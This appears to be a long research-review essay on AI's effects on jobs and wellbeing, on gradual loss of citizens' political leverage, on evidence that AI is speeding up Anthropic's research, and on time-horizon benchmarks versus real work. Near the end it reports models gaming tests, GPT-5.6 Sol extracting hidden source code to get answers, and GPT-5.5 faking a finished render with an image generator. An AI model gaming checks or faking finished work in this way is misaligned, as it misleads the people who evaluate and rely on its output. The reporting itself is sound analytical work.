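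*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies of people who don't work or don't need to. The harm from losing a job goes well beyond the lost pay. After plant closures in Denmark, which has a generous welfare system, workers' risk of death was 79% higher in the year they lost their jobs and still 11% higher twenty years later. Unemployed people also become less satisfied with their lives, although their day-to-day mood is often about the same as that of people with jobs, perhaps because they spend more time on leisure.

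The psychologist Marie Jahoda thought work supplied five things besides money: a structure for the day, social contact, status, regular activity and a shared purpose. A study of unemployed Australians compared her theory with the rival view that unemployment harms people mainly through lack of money. Financial strain was the best predictor of how people felt. Status, structure and shared purpose also mattered, but social contact and regular activity did not.

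Retired people lack jobs too, yet over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. One study found that wellbeing changed little through retirement for about 70% of people, and dipped and then recovered for another 25%. The study included only people who lived for at least about eight years after retiring, so it may overstate how well retirees do. The 20–30% who feel they were forced to retire do much worse. Unemployed people can become happier when they reach retirement age because they are no longer expected to have a job, even though their income and daily routine stay the same.

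This suggests that a good part of the harm comes from being out of work while others expect you to work. That expectation might fade if AI took everyone's job at once, but if it took only a fifth of jobs, the expectation would stay and the people who lost them would feel all of it.

Retirement also has drawbacks. Studies comparing countries with different pension ages find that retiring early reduces memory and other mental abilities, which is an argument for continuing to learn even when AI can supply the answers. The other benefits of a job may take little time to replace, since older people who volunteer benefit from as little as one hour a week and gain little more beyond two hours. Looking after grandchildren now and then also tends to improve grandparents' mental health, but being their main carer often makes it worse.

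*What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) reports a poll of 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only 26% of workers valued their job mainly for the pay. A third valued it for its own sake, 23% for the company of others and 17% for status. These shares were much the same for rich and poor, and for office and manual workers. A majority nonetheless said they would leave their job if someone guaranteed them their current salary.

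One in five would stay even if offered 120% of their salary to leave. Someone on $50,000 who turns down $60,000 a year is in effect paying $10,000 a year to keep working. The other groups seem less attached to their jobs. The median worker who valued the job for its own sake would leave for 80% of current pay, compared with 70% for those who valued it for the money. Once Jacobs adjusted for income, occupation and country, the average difference was about two percentage points, or five to six after allowing for people who refused every offer.

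In the American and Swedish studies that Chan and colleagues cite, 85–89% of lottery winners keep working. This seems to contradict Jacobs's result, but lottery winners keep the prize whether or not they work, while Jacobs's respondents had to choose between the job and the guaranteed income. Lottery winners also often cut their hours or take unpaid leave, which suggests that many people would like less work rather than none.

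### Chess after computers overtook people

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. About ten years later, programs on ordinary computers were stronger than any human player. People stayed interested in the game. Chess.com, which opened in 2007, announced its 100 millionth registered member in December 2022 and passed 200 million in 2025. On a single day in January 2023, ten million members used the site.

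Some of this growth has little to do with chess itself. People can register more than once, many used to play in clubs or at home, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many beginners. The figures still show that an activity can thrive for decades after machines become better at it. Computers even helped, by giving every amateur a strong free coach and letting spectators see who is winning.

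Chess has not become a better way to earn a living, even though far more people now play it. The 1995 match between Kasparov and Viswanathan Anand had a prize fund of about $1.5 million. The 2024 world championship offered $2.5 million, which is less after inflation.

Chess also depends on banning computer assistance. In correspondence chess, where players may consult computers, the great majority of top-level games now end in draws. Online sites have to spend heavily on catching cheats. Some players do become discouraged. Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players, lost to Google DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, explaining that even as the world's best player he would face something he could not defeat. AI had put his goal of being the best at Go out of reach, but club players already knew that someone was better than them.

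Games are an easy case for Danaher, since nobody who isn't playing needs the result. A medical researcher who wants to cure a disease can't get the same satisfaction from a contest that excludes AI, because patients would rightly want the faster cure.

### Why governments might need people less

Hobbies won't help much if people lose their say in how society is run. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen gradually, without any AI seizing power or disobeying its owners.

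People influence governments and companies openly, by voting, striking or taking their money elsewhere, and also just by being needed. The second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it. A state needs workers to tax, soldiers to fight and officials to carry out its orders, so it has reason to educate people, keep them healthy and avoid provoking them too much. Companies need staff, and customers with wages to spend.

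A strike's power over a government depends partly on how much of the government's revenue comes from workers. If 80% comes from wages and what people buy with them, and half of all workers stop for a month, that month's revenue falls by 40%. If AI companies later supply 90% of revenue and workers only 10%, the same strike would reduce it by 5%.

Governments have also relied on people to use force, and those people can refuse. On 9 October 1989, about 70,000 people marched in Leipzig against the East German government, and the security forces sent to stop them did not open fire. Their commanders had to consider that their men might disobey an order to shoot. Automated surveillance and weapons would remove that restraint, and might let a state stop protests before they began.

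Kulveit and colleagues think the usual remedies could make things worse. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on it for their living but lose leverage over it, because it no longer depends on them. Companies can also spend some of their AI profits on influencing laws and public opinion. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say. In the worst one, AI-run businesses price them out of land, energy and food.

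### Oil states and pensioners

The closest comparison is with *rentier states*, which get their revenue from sources such as oil instead of taxes on their citizens. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that governments become less responsive when they need people less. A rentier government can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay no taxes have less reason to demand political influence.

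Researchers disagree about how strong this effect is. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared countries and found that those exporting more oil tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed individual countries over many decades and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Many oil states were autocracies to begin with. Norway had been a democracy for decades when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one. But it still needs its workers and taxes them heavily, so its example shows that a democracy can survive sudden wealth, not that it can survive when the state doesn't need its people's work or taxes.

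Rich democracies also support millions of people who produce nothing for the market. Italy spends about 16% of its GDP on public pensions, and politicians in most rich countries take a political risk when they cut pensions. Votes can evidently protect people whose work nobody needs. One could reply that pensioners have already paid in, that younger voters expect to be old one day, and that the state still relies on everyone of working age. No democracy has yet had to support a large majority of adults who have never worked and never will.

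frmsaul (2026), in *Inequality <> Democracy <> ASI*, a forum post, expects voters to become more demanding. On this view, they put up with inequality because they believe it buys economic growth. Once superintelligent AI does all the work and allocates all the capital, inequality no longer buys anything, and voters will turn against it. This would be a powerful check if elections still decided who governs, but that is exactly what Kulveit and colleagues doubt would last.

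Another objection, raised in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), is that accounts of gradual change assume AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. People who see their position slipping might use the power they still have to slow AI down, which they could do most effectively early on.

Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that governments' incentives would change, but they don't estimate how much or how fast. Their argument also depends on AI replacing people in nearly everything. If a country still couldn't run without its electricians, nurses and soldiers, those workers would keep some of the leverage that office workers had lost.

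### Decisions someone must answer for

A society could decide to keep people in some roles even if AI performed them better. In slides published by the Bank of England, Korinek lists roles that might remain human for fundamental reasons, including overseeing AI, religious practice, human connection, sport and the arts.

Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to the Catholic World News article *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. Voters can remove a legislator, and a court can jail an official who takes bribes. Shutting down a faulty model may prevent further mistakes, but it isn't clear who would be held responsible for the ones it had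 already made.

Another reason for jurors to be human is that they live under the law they apply, and they can acquit in spite of the evidence if they think a prosecution is unjust. People have legislators partly because they want to make their own laws, just as an adult may want to run her own life even if someone else would run it better.

The legal scholar Eugene Volokh takes the contrary view in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He argues that if an AI's written opinions persuade a panel of evaluators at least as well as those of human judges, we should be willing to let it decide cases, because the quality of the judgment matters and not what goes on inside the judge. His case is strongest where human justice is slow or expensive. For example, a tenant facing a year's wait for a hearing over a lost deposit might reasonably prefer a good AI judge that could rule the same day.

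Volokh's test covers one opinion at a time, so it misses a political danger. A government that wants to control the courts has to replace or intimidate human judges one by one, and some will resist. If every court used the same model, whoever controlled it could change all their verdicts at once. This risk matters far more in treason trials than in disputes over deposits, so a country could sensibly automate only the deposit disputes.

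A person kept in the role can exercise real judgement only if they have time to examine the case, some information that doesn't come from the AI under review, and the power to refuse without losing their job. A judge who has to approve 300 AI-drafted rulings in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, so she will sign nearly all of them and take the blame for the bad ones. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

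### Policies on income and ownership

Economists at Google DeepMind have started to assess policies for both income and influence. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) judge eleven policies on welfare and resilience, agency and democratic empowerment, durability across different futures, and feasibility. A Google DeepMind research paper with the same title uses an automated multi-agent method to assess twenty-four measures, and recommends starting with a negative income tax backed by targeted industrial policy.

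Under a negative income tax, the government pays people whose earnings fall below a certain level. Suppose it guarantees $20,000 and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned. Someone with no earnings receives $20,000, someone who earns $20,000 receives another $10,000, and payments stop at $40,000. Payments grow automatically as wages fall, so the policy works whether wages fall a little or a lot. It protects people's income well but seems to protect their agency less well, because a later government could lower the guarantee just when they had nothing else to live on.

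The ratings below apply the same two criteria to some of the main proposals. They are inferences from the evidence on oil states, state jobs and pensions, not scores from Jacobs and Imas.

| Policy | Income if most wages collapse | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| Negative income tax | High | Low to medium: people can refuse bad jobs but depend on the state |
| Guaranteed state jobs | High | Medium: structure and status, but the state is the employer |
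| Dividend from a public fund | High if the fund is large | Medium: politicians control the fund |
| Shares that each citizen owns | High if people keep them | Highest: a government would have to take property away |
| Retraining | Low | High only while there are jobs to train for |

State jobs have a reasonable record on wellbeing. In 2001, most Gulf states employed over 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and Chan and colleagues report that public employees in Arab countries are happier than private ones. But these jobs were unusually well paid and undemanding, and many young people preferred to stay unemployed until one came up. In the United States, men who took part in a 1930s work programme, the Civilian Conservation Corps, lived about a year longer and earned 4.6% more over their lifetimes. Financial dependence has drawbacks even within a family, where spouses who rely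 on their partner's income find it harder to leave an unhappy marriage.

Polling in Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* found that Americans preferred a jobs guarantee to a universal basic income. The most popular form of ownership for robots and AI systems was an equal share for every citizen, with only a modest difference between the parties.

Alaska shows why it matters who owns the assets. The state has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil-funded investment fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and the next year the state's supreme court ruled that it had to compete for funding like any other programme. If each Alaskan had owned shares in the fund, the governor could not have cut the payment with a veto. But some residents would have sold their shares years earlier, perhaps to people who were already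 rich.

All of these policies need funding. Individual income and payroll taxes supply more than 80% of US federal revenue, and Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that the traditional tax base will erode as labour's share of income falls. They recommend taxing *rents*, meaning returns above the minimum needed to make an investment worthwhile. If investors would build a data centre for an 8% return and it earns 30%, the government can tax part of the extra 22 percentage points without discouraging them from building it.

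In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho point out that people with few savings when AGI arrives could be left with no way to support themselves. Workers and voters have more bargaining power while employers still need them, so they could more easily win a share in AI companies before most wages fall.

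## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

How long workers keep that bargaining power depends largely on whether better AI has already begun to speed up AI research. People who expect AI to replace the best human researchers in 2027 think it has. People who expect AGI around 2050 can doubt this, or accept it but expect the gains to stay inside the labs. *When AI Builds AI*, a Georgetown University workshop report by Toner, Beers and colleagues, describes a similar split among specialists. Some take the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of earlier software. Until November 2026, most of the evidence came from AI companies.

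### What METR found at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a METR team studied Anthropic's internal records for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. The data covered unreleased models, though the team did not ask to try them. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

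Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers go faster. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR acknowledged readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI) had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum post that redraws METR's graph, shows the new trend as about 29 points a year, which would make the old one about 15.

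The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the newest unreleased models raised it from about 1.7 to 1.9. With public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic made a single leap with its Mythos models and otherwise kept to its old pace.

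When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. The main analysis may understate Anthropic's earlier progress and so exaggerate the later acceleration, in which case 1.4 may be closer to the truth. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which could make the comparison with them misleading.

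METR's overall judgement is that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, though not everyone on the team agreed. The judgement is based partly on the evidence that Anthropic removed, and it covers only well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large role in late 2025.

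Lifland and colleagues get their factor of 1.7 by taking 80% of the doubling on a logarithmic scale. Taking 80% of the extra speed gives 1.8. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the 80% figure, on which Anthropic's staff had no consensus. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause. A third favoured a cause other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

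The blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's scores didn't speed up until late 2025. Each company sped up once, by about the same factor, and nobody attributed OpenAI's speedup to AI doing the research, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic may have started large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI.

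Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this account. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of ability, which reasoning models seemed to cause. The account would also help explain why the estimate drops to 1.4 when METR includes other developers, since some of them had sped up before October 2025. On the published data, I find this account about as convincing as METR's explanation. Unpublished evidence may have given METR good reason to prefer its own, but outsiders can't tell whether it did.

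dprkay tried a compromise, fitting a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. The fit was quite good. dprkay suspects that progress was about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently, but warns that the whole pattern could be noise.

### Anthropic's own threshold

According to Cotra's summary, Anthropic's safety policy of July 2026 had already set two conditions for a "dramatic" acceleration. The company must observe, or expect, overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to more computation or other inputs.

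Anthropic wrote in the documents for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has. That is a reasonable reading, but METR compared recent progress with the average rate over nineteen months, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a stretch before late 2025. If an earlier stretch was faster than the average, the policy's ratio would be below 2.

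Anthropic's public statements lagged behind its private ones. According to Brinsa, its public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a speed-up factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed its early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from them was low.

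### From a doubling of progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled Anthropic's overall progress, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra explains why with a two-step calculation.

The growth rate of effective compute is the sum of the growth rates of training computation and algorithmic efficiency. Let software supply a share s of normal growth and hardware the rest. If hardware keeps its old pace and total growth doubles, software has to go k times as fast, where

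(1 − s) + s × k = 2, so k = 1 + 1/s

Software must improve 3 times as fast if it normally supplies half of the growth, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two-thirds. Cotra puts the figure at 2.5 to 3.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. In Cotra's model, where labour and experiments count equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so tripling its pace with no extra chips takes 9 times as much effective labour. Allowing for doubt about how large the acceleration is and how much of it is due to AI, Cotra estimates a software speed-up of 2 to 3 times and a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times.

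The last adjustment is for ideas getting harder to find. In a simple example, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes 20% more research effort than the one before, and a lab normally manages two doublings a year, with hiring and new chips supplying the extra effort. Making software progress 2.5 times as fast with AI at first takes a labour uplift of 6.25. After six months the lab has made two and a half doublings instead of one, so the next doubling needs about 31% more effort than it would have at the old pace. Because effort grows only with the square root of labour, labour has to rise by 73%, which means the uplift must grow from 6.25 to almost 11 to keep progress at its new speed.

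These numbers are invented, but Cotra makes the same kind of adjustment and gets an uplift of roughly ten, though the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

The result depends most on how much of the acceleration comes from AI and how much labour matters compared with experiments. In the table below, software supplies half of normal growth, and the uplifts exclude the adjustment for ideas getting harder to find.

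| Overall speed-up due to AI | Software speed-up needed | Uplift if labour counts for two-thirds | Uplift if it counts for half | Uplift if it counts for a third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 5.8 | 14 |
| 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 9.0 | 27 |

If Anthropic's true rate is 1.3 times the old one, the low end of METR's range, then AI accounts for a 1.2-fold speed-up. A two- or threefold uplift would then explain the whole speed-up.

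Cotra also assumes that the number of chips for experiments stayed on its old trend, which Tadepalli disputes. If Anthropic's researchers had twice as many of these chips as the trend implies, they would need only half the uplift in every row of the middle column.

### Whether staff reports confirm it

Cotra notes that a tenfold uplift is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. In October, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. They answered by clicking emoji in informal Slack polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

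METR has long been wary of such surveys. METR (2026) criticised one in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". After an earlier survey put the productivity uplift at fourfold, Redwood Research asked Anthropic, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, to publish the question and how long respondents had spent answering it.

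Experiments would be better evidence, but they have become hard to run. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report that AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower in METR's first trial, in early 2025. A second trial, begun that August with newer tools, lost many developers who didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't accurately time developers who ran several agents at once. Becker and colleagues concluded from these problems that the results were unreliable.

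The amount of code merged gives a rough lower limit on the speedup. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. In a July 2026 METR research note, Thomas Kwa estimates that under standard economic assumptions, this implies a more than twofold uplift from coding agents alone.

The match between ten and twelve is therefore weak support. If Anthropic's staff overestimate their uplift threefold, the true figure is 4. In Cotra's model, an uplift of 4 makes software progress twice as fast and total progress 1.5 times as fast before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find, which is also within METR's range.

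### Google DeepMind's contrary finding

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published a month before METR's assessment, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that people were still involved even in the parts of the work AI was starting to automate. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal index of AI ability had risen at a steady rate. The lab's newest model scored above that trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and investment in the organisation.

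The 88% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because an engineer who used to write five changes a week might now steer AI through twenty, quadrupling their output even though every change still needs a person. The steady index is stronger evidence against the view that AI is speeding up research, because it measures the result. It also shows that a lab can let AI write most of its code without improving its models any faster, so writing code was probably not what had limited DeepMind's progress.

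DeepMind may also be some way behind Anthropic in automating research. If so, we would expect an acceleration at Anthropic and not at DeepMind under Cotra's account. But the findings also fit nostalgebraist's account, in which each lab speeds up when it adopts a new training method.

The lab has since changed its message. In an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He may have been referring to newer models than the October report covered. Still, a leader's remark about a product is weaker evidence than a measured trend, so I would give more weight to the October finding until the lab publishes a new one.

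### What could slow the loop

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Anthropic also removed the analysis behind this finding, so outsiders have to consider for themselves what might slow the acceleration.

The most immediate limit is the supply of chips for experiments. A lab might have enough chips to run 100 experiments a week, but only enough staff time to write 40. If AI lets the staff write 400, the lab can run all 100, which is 2.5 times as many as before, and faster coding won't raise that number. Any further gain has to come from choosing the best 100 of the 400, or from designing smaller experiments that give the same answer. The researcher who used to skip experiments for lack of time may have been describing the easy gain that comes before chips run short.

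Running the agents also takes chips. dprkay cites an OpenAI chart in which daily token spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500. At that rate, it would reach about $250,000 a day six months later. Even if the tokens cost OpenAI only a tenth of the listed price, as dprkay supposes, the company could afford just a few more doublings. Cheaper models would postpone the limit, but not for long if spending kept growing this fast.

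Progress also slows, more gradually, because ideas get harder to find. If AI's help stopped growing at a tenfold uplift, the lab would at first progress at twice its old rate. But it would use up the easier ideas sooner, so its pace would drift back towards the old rate.

Some research tasks also have no clear answer to train on. In the same month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's tests of public models, which included more open-ended work, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

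However, models are improving at this kind of work. A year earlier, METR rated their test designs "clearly below the bar". It now rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to stay hard to establish.

METR understood that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers there described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might. METR's evidence so far is mostly about AI helping people do research, and people still decide which experiments are worth running.

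### What data would decide the matter

Anthropic and its rivals already hold most of the data that would distinguish AI that helps more and more from a one-off gain.

| What the labs could publish | If AI's help keeps growing | If the gain was a one-off |
|---|---|---|
| AECI scores up to October 2027, including unreleased models | They rise by well over 29 points in the year | They rise by about 29 points or fewer |
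| Chips for experiments since 2024 | They stayed on trend while progress sped up | They rose sharply just before progress did |
| METR's analysis repeated at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Each lab speeds up as it automates more | Each lab speeds up when it changes its training method |
| Results from teams that lose the best models for a month, chosen at random | They fall further behind in each new trial | They fall behind by about the same amount each time |
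| Scores on research tasks without clear answers | They keep rising, even if later than coding | They stay flat while coding improves |

AECI scores alone would take a long time to settle the question. If the old rate was 15 points a year, METR's interval allows a current rate of about 23 to 43. If progress doubled in speed again over the coming year, it would add roughly 43 points, which is the top of that range. The number of chips used for experiments could be more informative, and sooner, because the labs already have records of it.

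A randomized trial inside an AI lab would give the clearest evidence of how much AI contributes. The lab could assign whole teams to work with or without AI, which avoids the problem of volunteers who refuse to work without it. But a company racing its competitors would have to deliberately slow down some of its own researchers. A month-long trial might also be too short to show effects on anything but small experiments.

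Secrecy is a more basic obstacle. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish granted that the redactions made METR's work hard for outsiders to check, but defended them as a way to protect commercial secrets that might help rivals speed up. Companies could publish some of the data without revealing much. For example, a company could report the number of chips it uses for experiments as a multiple of its 2024 level, without disclosing the number itself or what it runs on them. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators see the full report even if competitors never do.

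## Does ability in tests turn into finished work, jobs and pay?

AI can make Anthropic's researchers several times faster without anyone outside the company losing a job. For AI to change employment more widely, models that do well in tests must also produce work that customers accept, that work must become something people use, and employers must change whom they hire or what they pay. Researchers have measured all of these steps, and the effects are very large in tests but get smaller at almost every step after that.

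### How METR measures the time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length. A model then attempts every task six times. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the team fits a logistic curve to the results, which gives the model's chance of success on a task of length t. If H is the 50% horizon, the curve is

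chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × log₂(H/t)))

When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The number b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

For February and March 2026, METR put the best public models at about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The second figure is an eighth of the first, or three halvings, which makes b about 0.46. On the same curve, such a model would reach 95% success only on tasks of about nine minutes and 99% only on tasks of under a minute. (METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.)

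| Models | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Best public models, early 2026 | 12 hours (5 to 61) | 1.5 hours (50 minutes to 2 hours 40) |
| Labs' internal models, early 2026 | 16 hours or more | 3 to 4 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, November 2026 | About a working week | About 5 hours, if still an eighth |

The last row comes from the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, except for the 80% figure, which is an extrapolation. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the time horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. The forum post *METR time horizons now 10x/year* had already described that pace and predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, but it hasn't slowed yet. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, recalls a January forecast that the horizon would be roughly 15 to 40 hours, at most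 a working week, by the end of the year.

The growth rate is more trustworthy than the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data with realistic uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But if METR's professionals were systematically faster or slower than typical ones, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon might really be 17 or 92 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take people eight hours or more. The November suite has longer tasks, but METR estimated the human times for most of them.

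The horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) finds that reasonable alternatives lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise 80% horizons by up to 100%. The largest changes would put the early 2026 horizons at about eight hours and three hours respectively, so much of the gap between them may come from the curve rather than the models.

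*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Models also pass some tests by breaking the rules. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and found that its horizon depended heavily on how METR counted runs in which the model broke the rules, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes as illegitimate.

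Even an accurate 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do an employee's week of work. The people METR pays know nothing about the project beforehand, so it compares their times to those of a new hire or a contractor. Someone who has worked on the same code for years would be faster. The tasks also have clear criteria that a computer can check, and work that meets them may still not satisfy a colleague. According to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), software maintainers rejected half of the AI code changes that had passed SWE-bench, a widely used coding test, because of poor quality or broken conventions.

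### What happens on employees' own tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how well the company's agents do the work its researchers give them. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs finished models.

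A model with a 40-hour horizon and the same b as before should succeed on about 85% of three-hour tasks, so 46% is a big shortfall. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam, an author and investor, compares the two kinds of measurement at 80% success. His horizons extrapolated from METR's tests are 33 times as long as the one measured inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one measured inside Google. According to Faisal, Naam's horizons for real work are nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI.

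Naam lists "impossible tasks" among the objections he has received, and they matter a great deal when the target is an 80% success rate. Suppose 15% of the tasks researchers request can't be done, perhaps because a file no longer exists. An agent must then succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. On METR's curve, that cuts the five-hour horizon to 38 minutes. But impossible tasks can't easily explain the 46%, because nearly half of all requests would have to be impossible.

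Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, forecasts that date milestones by extending METR's trend will be an increasingly poor guide to AI's progress on real work. But the data cover only four months at one company, and Anthropic, which may be well ahead, hasn't published comparable data.

### Tests built from paid work

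OpenAI's GDPval test covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. It has 1,320 tasks, of which OpenAI has published 220 (Arora, 2025, *GDPVAL*). The tasks include legal briefs, slide decks and sales forecasts, and take a professional about seven hours on average. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and rate the AI's work as better, equally good or worse (Transformer, *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work*).

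In the first results, from September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest. Graders rated its work at least as good as the professional's 47.6% of the time, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). By December, GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9%. That was a year ago, and newer models presumably do better.

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built from real freelance commissions, gives a very different impression. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields, worth more than $140,000 in all, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI puts the median project at about 11.5 hours of work and $200. Human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 passed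 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index came out less than a year earlier.

GPT-5.2 also scored 2.5% on the index, although it matched or beat professionals on most GDPval tasks. The kind of work probably explains this gap better than the length of the tasks, because models do no worse on index projects that take people longer. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted an animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Such projects require an agent to operate design software and notice what looks wrong. On one floor-plan project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce the picture of its 3D model, which made the model look finished.

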